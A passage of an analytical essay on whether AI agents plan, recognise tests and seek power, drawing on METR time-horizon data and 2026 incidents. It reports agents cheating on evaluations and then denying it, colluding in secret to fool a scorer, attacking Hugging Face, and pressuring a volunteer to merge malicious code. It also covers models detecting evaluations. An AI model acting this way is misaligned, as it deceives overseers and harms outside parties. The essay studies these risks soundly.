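METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026, adding much longer tasks and some that require judgment (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

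The near-term premise depends much less on the choice of doubling time than on whether the growth continues and whether success at METR's tasks carries over to the kinds of work that bring power. Getting from 16 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes seven doublings, or about two years at 3.6 months per doubling and about four years at seven months. At either rate, AI systems would reach that level long before Carlsmith's 2070.

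### Failure at a constant rate

If a system can do an eight-hour task, it is natural to ask why it can't do a 16-hour task by working through two eight-hour tasks in a row. The philosopher Toby Ord offered an explanation. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of task time, measured in human minutes. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

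$$P(t) = 0.5^{t/h}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares an agent's chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one task has a 25% chance of completing a task twice as long. Ord thought the likely cause was that long tasks contain many steps, failing any one step ruins the whole task, and agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The proposal also predicts the 80% horizon. Setting $0.5^{t/h} = 0.8$ gives

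$$t = h \times \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32h$$

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, $h$ was 59 minutes, so the prediction was 19 minutes. METR had measured 15 minutes, which is close given the noise in the data.

Claude Opus 4.5 fits Ord's model much worse. Its 50% horizon on METR's earlier set of tasks was 289 minutes, so Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. A curve of METR's form that passes through both measured values has $\beta \approx 0.58$ and differs from Ord's curve at every task length except 289 minutes.

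| Human time | Success at a constant failure rate | Success on the curve through METR's two values |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 32% | 43% |
| 40 hours | 0.3% | 22% |

Opus 4.5 was less dependable on short tasks than Ord's model implies, and probably better on long ones. At the constant failure rate in Ord's model, Opus 4.5 would almost never complete a week-long plan. The other curve gives it a 22% chance, but that figure is only an illustration, because the last row extends the curve far beyond the tasks that METR had tested well. Even on that curve, Opus 4.5 wasn't reliable enough for a person to trust it with a half-hour job.

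In 2026, Ord changed his mind and concluded that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on" (quoted in Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). On this view, an agent that has worked for an hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second hour than it was in the first.

Zhao argues that the curve can't show this, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of a set of tasks and 1,000 minutes on the other half, and its failure rate stays constant throughout each task. At a length of 100 minutes it succeeds about 47% of the time on average, almost always on the easier tasks. If the average also reflected a constant failure rate, doubling the length to 200 minutes would square the success rate, giving 22%. The average is actually 44%, because the agent was already failing nearly all the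 harder tasks at 100 minutes. The average therefore makes the agent seem to become more reliable as it works, even though it doesn't. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

In METR's data, GPT-5's success varied a good deal among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

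Zhao shows that repeated attempts at a task provide information that a single success rate does not. If every task has a constant failure rate, succeeding twice at a task of length $t$ is as likely as succeeding once at an equally demanding task of length $2t$. The length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four attempts should therefore be a quarter of its ordinary horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that found the ordinary horizon was less than two and a half times this length, so the outcomes of repeated attempts agree more often than a constant failure rate would predict.

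That could mean that agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on, the opposite of Ord's revised view. It could also mean that human time is a loose measure of how hard a task is for a machine. Zhao can't tell from METR's data which explanation is right. The result for the newer set of tasks also depends on how METR obtained the human times. To distinguish the two explanations, an experiment would have to give agents the same task at several lengths.

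Retrying can make an agent more reliable if its failures are random and someone can check the results, but it doesn't help with kinds of task that the agent always fails. Suppose GPT-5 always fails a third of tasks of the length it was tackling. If a plan requires ten different tasks of that length, selected at random, the chance that it includes none of those GPT-5 always fails is $(2/3)^{10}$, or under 2%. A person who assigns work to an agent can avoid the tasks it fails, but a system that has to overcome opponents can't choose which problems they create.

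Ord also noticed that people's success fell more slowly on longer tasks than a constant failure rate implies. Human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would succeed about 0.4% of the time on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. People may be better than AI systems at correcting earlier errors. But the graph also combines people of different ability, which can produce the same pattern as combining tasks of different difficulty.

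### Tidy tasks and a model that cheated

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's Time Horizon 1.1 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. METR (2026) called the set nearly saturated in February 2026, a month after introducing it.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, drawing partly on limitations that METR itself had listed. A program has to be able to score every task, which leaves little room for judgment. No task involves cooperating or competing with others. Few require the agent to economise on a scarce resource, and few carry a severe penalty for a mistake. Witkin also objects that the human times come from a very small and unrepresentative group.

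The last objection affects the horizon's length more than its growth rate. If METR's testers took twice as long as typical experts, correcting for this would halve every model's horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the testers lacked the background knowledge that people have in their own jobs. It compares a two-hour task to what a new employee could do in two hours.

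The absence of opponents and of the need for judgment is more serious, since an AI system seeking power would face both. METR found that its agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it assessed the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential growth but very different absolute horizons. So the growth isn't limited to programming, but a system with a horizon of a day in one field may have a horizon of minutes in another.

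In its November update, METR began to test judgment directly by asking models to design new evaluations of AI, which its own staff marked. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But according to the same report, METR rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Judgment therefore seems to be improving too, from a lower level.

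A different problem arose in June 2026, when METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. Sol's result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts, and R&D World reports all three resulting values.

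| Treatment of the cheating attempts | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours |

METR didn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Counting the attempts as failures probably underestimates Sol, since it might have completed the tasks without shortcuts. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes results from several of the longest tasks, where METR most needed them. The lowest value would put Sol slightly below Opus 4.6, and the highest would put it at nearly seven working weeks, so someone could make the trend look slower or faster by choosing a different value.

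### Reports from real work

In 2026, AI agents supervised by one engineer translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, into the programming language Rust in 11 days. A job of this size would once have taken a team far longer, although nobody timed a comparable human team. Translation suits agents unusually well because the old program determines what the new one must do, its tests can check each part, and several agents can work on different files at once. Anthropic owns Bun and sells coding agents, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The port is good evidence that agents can keep working through a large project when the goal is clear, but not that they could have chosen the goal.

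Anthropic also reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Humans supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each part. If the ratings favored Claude equally in both months, the rise is still informative, but the 26% is hard to interpret. Claude's share could also consist of many short tasks, so it doesn't measure how long Claude can work without help.

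METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, as Rodriguez describes. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in the research. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. The estimate is also about how useful the AI is to researchers, and a tool can be very useful without working alone for long.

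OpenAI reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully in its own research had needed human intervention. Fewer than half of the successes were therefore unaided, and the share of all attempts that succeeded without help must be lower still. If 60% of the attempts had succeeded, for example, fewer than 30% would have done so unaided. METR's time horizons count only unaided successes, so a company's count of completed tasks can make the same agents look much more capable than a METR horizon would.

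In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares METR's trend with figures from inside OpenAI and Google and concludes that forecasters have relied on the wrong data. He finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents could do with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks set by employees than on METR's original ones.

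This is strong evidence against assuming that an agent with a week-long horizon can do any week of office work. It is weaker evidence about the long-term trend, because four months is a short period and employees may give agents harder jobs as the agents improve. The evidence also comes from two companies' own working habits. If people interrupt an agent out of caution, the record will include interventions that the agent might not have needed.

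METR has tried to measure open-ended work in money instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, a problem that volunteers had worked on for two years. People needed about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, for each further 1% of speed. METR allowed the models up to $10,000 per attempt. GPT-5.5 achieved a gain of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. None of the models was cheaper than people beyond a budget of about $3,300. Agents seem to run out of good ideas sooner than people do, which a test with a fixed end point wouldn't show.

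### Running a shop for weeks

In 2025, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the company Andon Labs tested whether language models stay coherent over months of simulated shopkeeping, where each decision is easy but affects later ones. In their simulation, Vending-Bench, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day.

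Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, more than the $844 of the one person who tried it. But its results varied widely, and in its worst run it sold nothing. In one run it wrongly concluded that a delivery had arrived and, reasoning from that mistake, decided to close the business and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between such breakdowns and the point at which the model's context filled up, so a lack of room for its history probably wasn't the cause.

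Later models were much steadier. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average in a second version of the test, which covers a full simulated year. It avoided collapse but fell far short of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy could earn.

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet manage a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, while people did the physical work. The store lost money. Claude passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and let customers talk it into discounts. At one point it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

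In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave them better tools and made the shopkeeper check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The shop then mostly made a profit. As with Voyager in Minecraft, part of the improvement came from the required procedure rather than the models. Customers could still manipulate the shopkeeper. When journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* ran a similar machine in their newsroom, they persuaded it to give away its stock.

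Unlike METR's original tasks, the shop experiments involve other people and a running balance of money. The agents became much more persistent between early 2025 and early 2026, but people with their own aims could still talk them into bad decisions. A system that office workers can persuade to give up its profits would have trouble keeping power over people who wanted that power back. These results are too old to establish how the strongest models of late 2026 would behave.

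### Whose objectives the long tasks serve

Finishing a long task is much stronger evidence of agentic planning than conversing well. A system that only produced plausible next steps could converse well, but it would seldom debug a complicated program in which each fix changes the problem. Carlsmith counts a system as planning, whatever algorithm it uses, if an observer can predict its behaviour by assuming that it plans. As tasks grow longer and less repetitive, it becomes harder to predict an agent's success without that assumption.

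The evidence still doesn't prove that AI systems plan, because a programmer or a program can make a lot of progress with good habits and frequent error messages. To distinguish planning from habit, METR could change the objective halfway through a task, as in the experiments with rats. Software work also makes little use of knowledge about power, so a long time horizon is little evidence of strategic awareness.

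In all of these tests a person sets the goal, and that goal is enough to explain why the agent keeps working. An agent that spends the equivalent of a week on a program may have no goals beyond finishing it. As with the planning puzzles, this matters more for Carlsmith's later claims about unintended power-seeking than for his first claim.

Sol's cheating shows that an agent can pursue a different objective from the one its user intended. Sol aimed for a passing score instead of doing the job METR wanted done. But the score was part of the assignment, and nothing in the measurement suggests that Sol had a goal that would last beyond the assignment. In Vending-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a simulated customer a refund and then kept the money, though its instructions told it to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. The earlier model that wrote to the FBI had abandoned its assignment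 without pursuing any other goal effectively.

METR's time horizons can't show whether an agent has a goal beyond its assigned task, because METR records only whether the agent completed the task. An agent with such a goal might spend effort on something that didn't help with its current task, accept a worse result for the sake of it, and do the same again in unrelated tasks.

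## Signs that AI systems understand their situation and pursue goals of their own

METR's time horizons leave open what an agent understands about its own position. Carlsmith's third condition, strategic awareness, requires a system to plan with a reasonably accurate model of what gaining and keeping power would bring about. People who discuss recent AI behaviour often run together three things that bear on this condition differently:

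- An AI system may know that it is an AI system and that someone is testing it.
- It may pursue its task beyond the limits people have set.
- It may seek power because power is useful for whatever it is trying to do.

A system can do any of these without the next. A chatbot may recognise a test without changing its behaviour, and an agent that edits a file it was told to leave alone breaks a rule without gaining power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) pairs Carlsmith's condition with the claim that some systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use, though Hadshar notes that her claims and his are not identical. A system might meet only Carlsmith's condition if it understood money and governments well enough to plan for power but wrongly believed that it was still in training.

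### Recognising a test

Researchers call this kind of self-knowledge situational awareness. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) feared that a model with this awareness could score well on safety tests and then act harmfully after release. They studied one ability such a model would need, using facts from training that the prompt doesn't mention. They trained models on descriptions of a chatbot, without examples of its replies, and found to their surprise that the models could answer as that chatbot would. Hadshar points out that this worked only with particular training arrangements and artificially expanded training data. She also reports conflicting results from asking models about themselves directly. One group found that its models didn't know some basic facts about themselves or their training, while another group's model answered the same questions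 with 85% accuracy.

In 2024, Laine and colleagues published a much larger test, the Situational Awareness Dataset. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) reports that it has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories, and one part tests whether models can tell evaluation from real use. A dataset like this measures whether a model can answer questions about its situation, but not whether it would consider its situation without being asked.

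Some models considered, unprompted, whether they were being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) mentions that Claude 3 Opus did so while searching a text for information. When researchers showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet records of alignment tests, it often identified exactly what each test was for. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that a model can become more likely to mention being tested as its training continues.

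By September 2026, leading models often recognised evaluations, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark measures how well each model does this and how easily models can detect each evaluation. The second measurement matters because a model may spot a clumsy test without understanding much about its situation.

This ability weakens good test results as evidence of safety. Suppose a safe model passes a test 95% of the time, and a dangerous model that doesn't recognise the test passes 30% of the time. A pass is then about 3.2 times as likely from the safe model. Now suppose the dangerous model recognises the test 80% of the time and then passes as often as the safe one. Its overall pass rate is

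$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.82$$

and the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.2. (The figures are invented.) Bad results also become harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a staged scenario may act the part it thinks the scenario calls for.

Recognising tests is modest evidence for the near-term premise. It means that a model represents itself as part of the world, which a planner seeking power would probably need to do. But a model can recognise a test without understanding what it could do with a resource such as a bank account.

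### Beyond the permitted limits

In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) said that every model it had tested sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking evaluations. AISI counts an action as cheating if it serves the task's goal but is prohibited or outside the task's scope. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned afterwards, the models often did not admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. According to The Decoder, METR has collected 44 cases in which agents built by large AI companies went against users' wishes, escaped a test environment or fabricated results.

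The most closely studied incident took place the same month, when OpenAI ran a hacking evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of these agents discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of Sol.

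An estimated 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to complete in the permitted way. Within hours, the agents found a forbidden shortcut that produced correct answers. They concluded from a paper about the evaluation that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained each answer, so they spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. This search led to the attack on Hugging Face. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were wrong about the check and could have submitted their answers immediately for full marks.

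That mistake is good evidence of planning, because the agents spent days preparing against one particular check that they had only read about. A plan based on a false belief easily explains this, while a habit of cheating, which training can strengthen, doesn't explain it on its own.

The investigators had AI analyse the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

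| Motive that the analysis found | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploration in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

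These counts are rough. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check them in detail. The AI that did the analysis was Sol, and copies of Sol had joined the attack. The three researchers noticed that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the researchers took no payment and say that, apart from the cuts they mark, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions.

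Agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a proposal to email a real researcher. But these objections seldom made much difference. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and that they intended to deceive the scorer.

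In a second incident, later in July, people were the target. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models. In 10 of those runs, the models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

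Nine of the 10 runs came from Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts at the challenge, and one came from Sol, which made 35. The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs. These numbers don't give a reliable rate, because one agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

AISI had made the behaviour easier by deliberately allowing internet access, as Scientific American also reports, and by switching off the developers' safety filters. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. But some agents went beyond the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

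AISI concludes that the agents acted to complete the task it had given them. Like the attack on Hugging Face, the incident is strong evidence that agents will pursue an assigned goal in ways nobody approved, but much weaker evidence that the agents involved had any goals of their own.

### Work for other agents

Some agents in the Hugging Face incident did things that didn't serve their own tasks. They shared discoveries freely, and some handed over their notes when their time was running out. Others volunteered for experiments that would help the rest learn about the scorer but were likely to ruin their own attempts. An agent with a goal beyond its assignment might behave like this.

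Many volunteers had little to lose by their sacrifices, though, because they believed that they had already disqualified themselves. One agent invented a risky experiment, decided that the danger to its own score outweighed the benefit to others, and cancelled it.

Training may also account for the cooperation. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate through an approved tool. She said unapproved message boards had also appeared during training and may have helped agents earn rewards. An agent with that history might help others out of habit. But she argued that training could not have reinforced the whole plan, since the agents had never attacked Hugging Face before. She compared them to people, who have both instincts and a general ability to plan.

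Patel asked why the agents cared about a score that could no longer bring them any reward. Cotra replied that a system that tried hard only during training would be useless and developers would discard it, so they select for systems that keep trying to succeed in every setting. On this account, training gave the agents a goal that outlasted any single task, which was to get a passing result on whatever they were given. That goal is far from a fixed aim for how the world should be.

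### Power as a means

The argument that AI systems will seek power is that power helps with almost any goal, so a capable planner will tend to acquire some even if it doesn't value power for its own sake. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

A simple choice shows the reasoning. Suppose an agent can go left, to a single outcome, or right, to a junction from which it can reach any one of $n$ outcomes. If each of the $n+1$ outcomes is equally likely to be the one its goal ranks highest, the probability that going right is best is

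$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

The share of reward functions that favour keeping options open is 75% with three outcomes at the junction and 99% with 99. Hadshar cites proofs by Turner and colleagues that most reward functions favour this, as well as later results for agents that don't choose perfectly. But developers don't pick goals at random, and keeping options open falls far short of disempowering anyone. Thorstad's objection that nobody has shown agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree applies here.

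Hadshar judged the conceptual case strong and the empirical case weak. In 2023 she found simple artificial environments in which trained programs sought power, but no convincing example in the real world. Language models had given answers suggesting they would gather resources or resist changes to their goals, but she noted that saying so is different from doing it. She had interviewed six researchers, none sceptical of the risk, and some said observed behaviour accounted for only a small part of their concern. One explanation she considered for the lack of real-world examples was that systems were not yet capable or goal-directed enough.

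The 2026 incidents provide limited examples of power-seeking. Carlsmith defines power-seeking as active efforts by a system to gain and maintain power in ways its designers didn't intend, because of problems with its objectives. He loosely defines power as whatever helps many different agents reach many different objectives. Access to other people's computers fits that definition of power. In the table above, 66 of the 100 agents were looking for infrastructure or login details, and 44 were looking for anything that might prove useful. Cotra told Patel that the agents had also worked hard to get better internet access because it might help the group in general, though they had no specific account of how it would help them cheat. Nobody had suggested that the agents seek power, so a leading prompt can't explain this behavior.

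The agents' behavior suggests that they valued their access as a means to an end. One agent that had been directing many others hoped Hugging Face's computers might be connected to its own task. When its helpers found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. This resembles experiments in which a rat stops pressing a lever once the food has become unpleasant, although this was not a controlled experiment. Hugging Face later locked the remaining agents out. Wijk and colleagues print the reactions of three of them, which waited or informed the message board, and none of the three fought to get back in. Most of the coordinating agents had stopped running by then, so this is weak evidence of what a better organised group would do.

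The behaviour is therefore much better evidence for the "gain" half of Carlsmith's definition than for the "maintain" half. It is also evidence of strategic awareness in a narrow area, because the agents represented what more access would let them do and used that in their plans. The Mythos 5 agent in AISI's test went a little further by researching the software's maintainers and trying to influence one of them. Planning for lasting power over people would require a far broader understanding, and the agents in the first incident were wrong even about how someone would mark their work.

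### Engineering faults

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that the known faults of AI systems are engineering problems, not signs of strategic awareness. He says models state falsehoods confidently because they complete patterns from incomplete data, not because they mean to deceive, and that they repeat biases in their training text. He regards their flattery of users as excessive deference, the opposite of pursuing power. He accepts that making systems reliably pursue what people want is still difficult, but holds that standard techniques have made catastrophic failures far rarer.

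He is right that errors, bias and flattery are poor evidence of strategic awareness, and Hadshar had said much the same about flattery. But his paper is dated 30 November 2025. In later incidents, agents knew they were exceeding their authority and worked for days to fool a scorer, which is a different kind of fault from excessive deference.

The incidents still had engineering causes. OpenAI's agents faced impossible tasks, while AISI's had open internet access and nobody monitored their runs in real time. Cotra writes that, according to OpenAI's own report, some training runs had reinforced attacks on infrastructure. El Louadi could fairly call all of these defects. Finding them gives developers something to fix, but it doesn't show that the systems can't plan, because a badly chosen reward can produce a system that plans competently for the wrong result.

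El Louadi also argues that decades without any sign of strategic misalignment should make people more sceptical of the theory that predicts it. But for most of that time no system was capable of such behaviour, so its absence is almost no evidence either way. Only the record of capable agents can provide much evidence, and that record is short.

### Staged scenes and borrowed stories

The 2026 incidents weaken the objection that a misbehaving model is merely continuing a scene written by researchers. Researchers often study bad behaviour by writing a scenario that invites it, but nobody at OpenAI or AISI had written a plot about attacking a company or deceiving a volunteer, and both targets were real. Remarks about scope also show that many of OpenAI's agents could distinguish the permitted target from Hugging Face.

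The evidence still supports a narrower version of this reading. Both incidents took place during hacking tests with safety filters switched off. AISI describes its evidence as mixed on whether the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario, and says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Patel suggested that a hacking task might prime a model to act criminally. Cotra thought it mattered more that the tasks were impossible, since an agent given an impossible biology task had also broken out of its test environment and cheated. She couldn't check this because OpenAI had shut down the main model.

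Imitation is harder to rule out. Hadshar suggested that language models might express a desire for power only because their training text contains similar passages, which is close to the idea of dialogue as role play. The agents on the message board wrote about the "collective", sacrifice and "permadeath", a term from video games. Cotra agrees that such concepts came from human writing.

But imitation doesn't make an action less effective. At first the investigators couldn't tell whether the agents' talk of holds and vetoes organised their work or was just play-acting. When they traced the projects from one agent to the next, they found that the agents had together achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone. Hadshar similarly argues that if a sufficiently capable system behaves as though it has learned the wrong goal, it is misaligned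 for practical purposes, whatever is going on inside it.

Imitation does matter for predicting what a system will do next. A system that copies stories should do badly in situations unlike any story it knows, and it may drop the role when the setting changes. The agents handled unfamiliar situations fairly well. When someone publicly challenged the Mythos 5 agent's code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. Both groups of agents stayed in one kind of task, so it is unknown whether such behaviour would continue in a different setting.

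Patel pointed out that copies of one model with nearly the same instructions tend to make the same choice, so 700 agents joining an attack is much closer to one observation than to 700 independent ones. This isn't reassuring, since the same similarity may help explain why no agent raised the alarm.

The incidents are also compatible with agents that aim only to pass their current test. Redwood Research, where Greenblatt is chief scientist, argues that agents could do lasting damage "even if models remain mostly myopic", for instance by establishing a permanent foothold inside an AI company. A plan can continue after the agent that began it stops, if the next agent finds its notes. This happened on a small scale in both incidents, when agents took over a predecessor's research at OpenAI and a predecessor's accounts at AISI.
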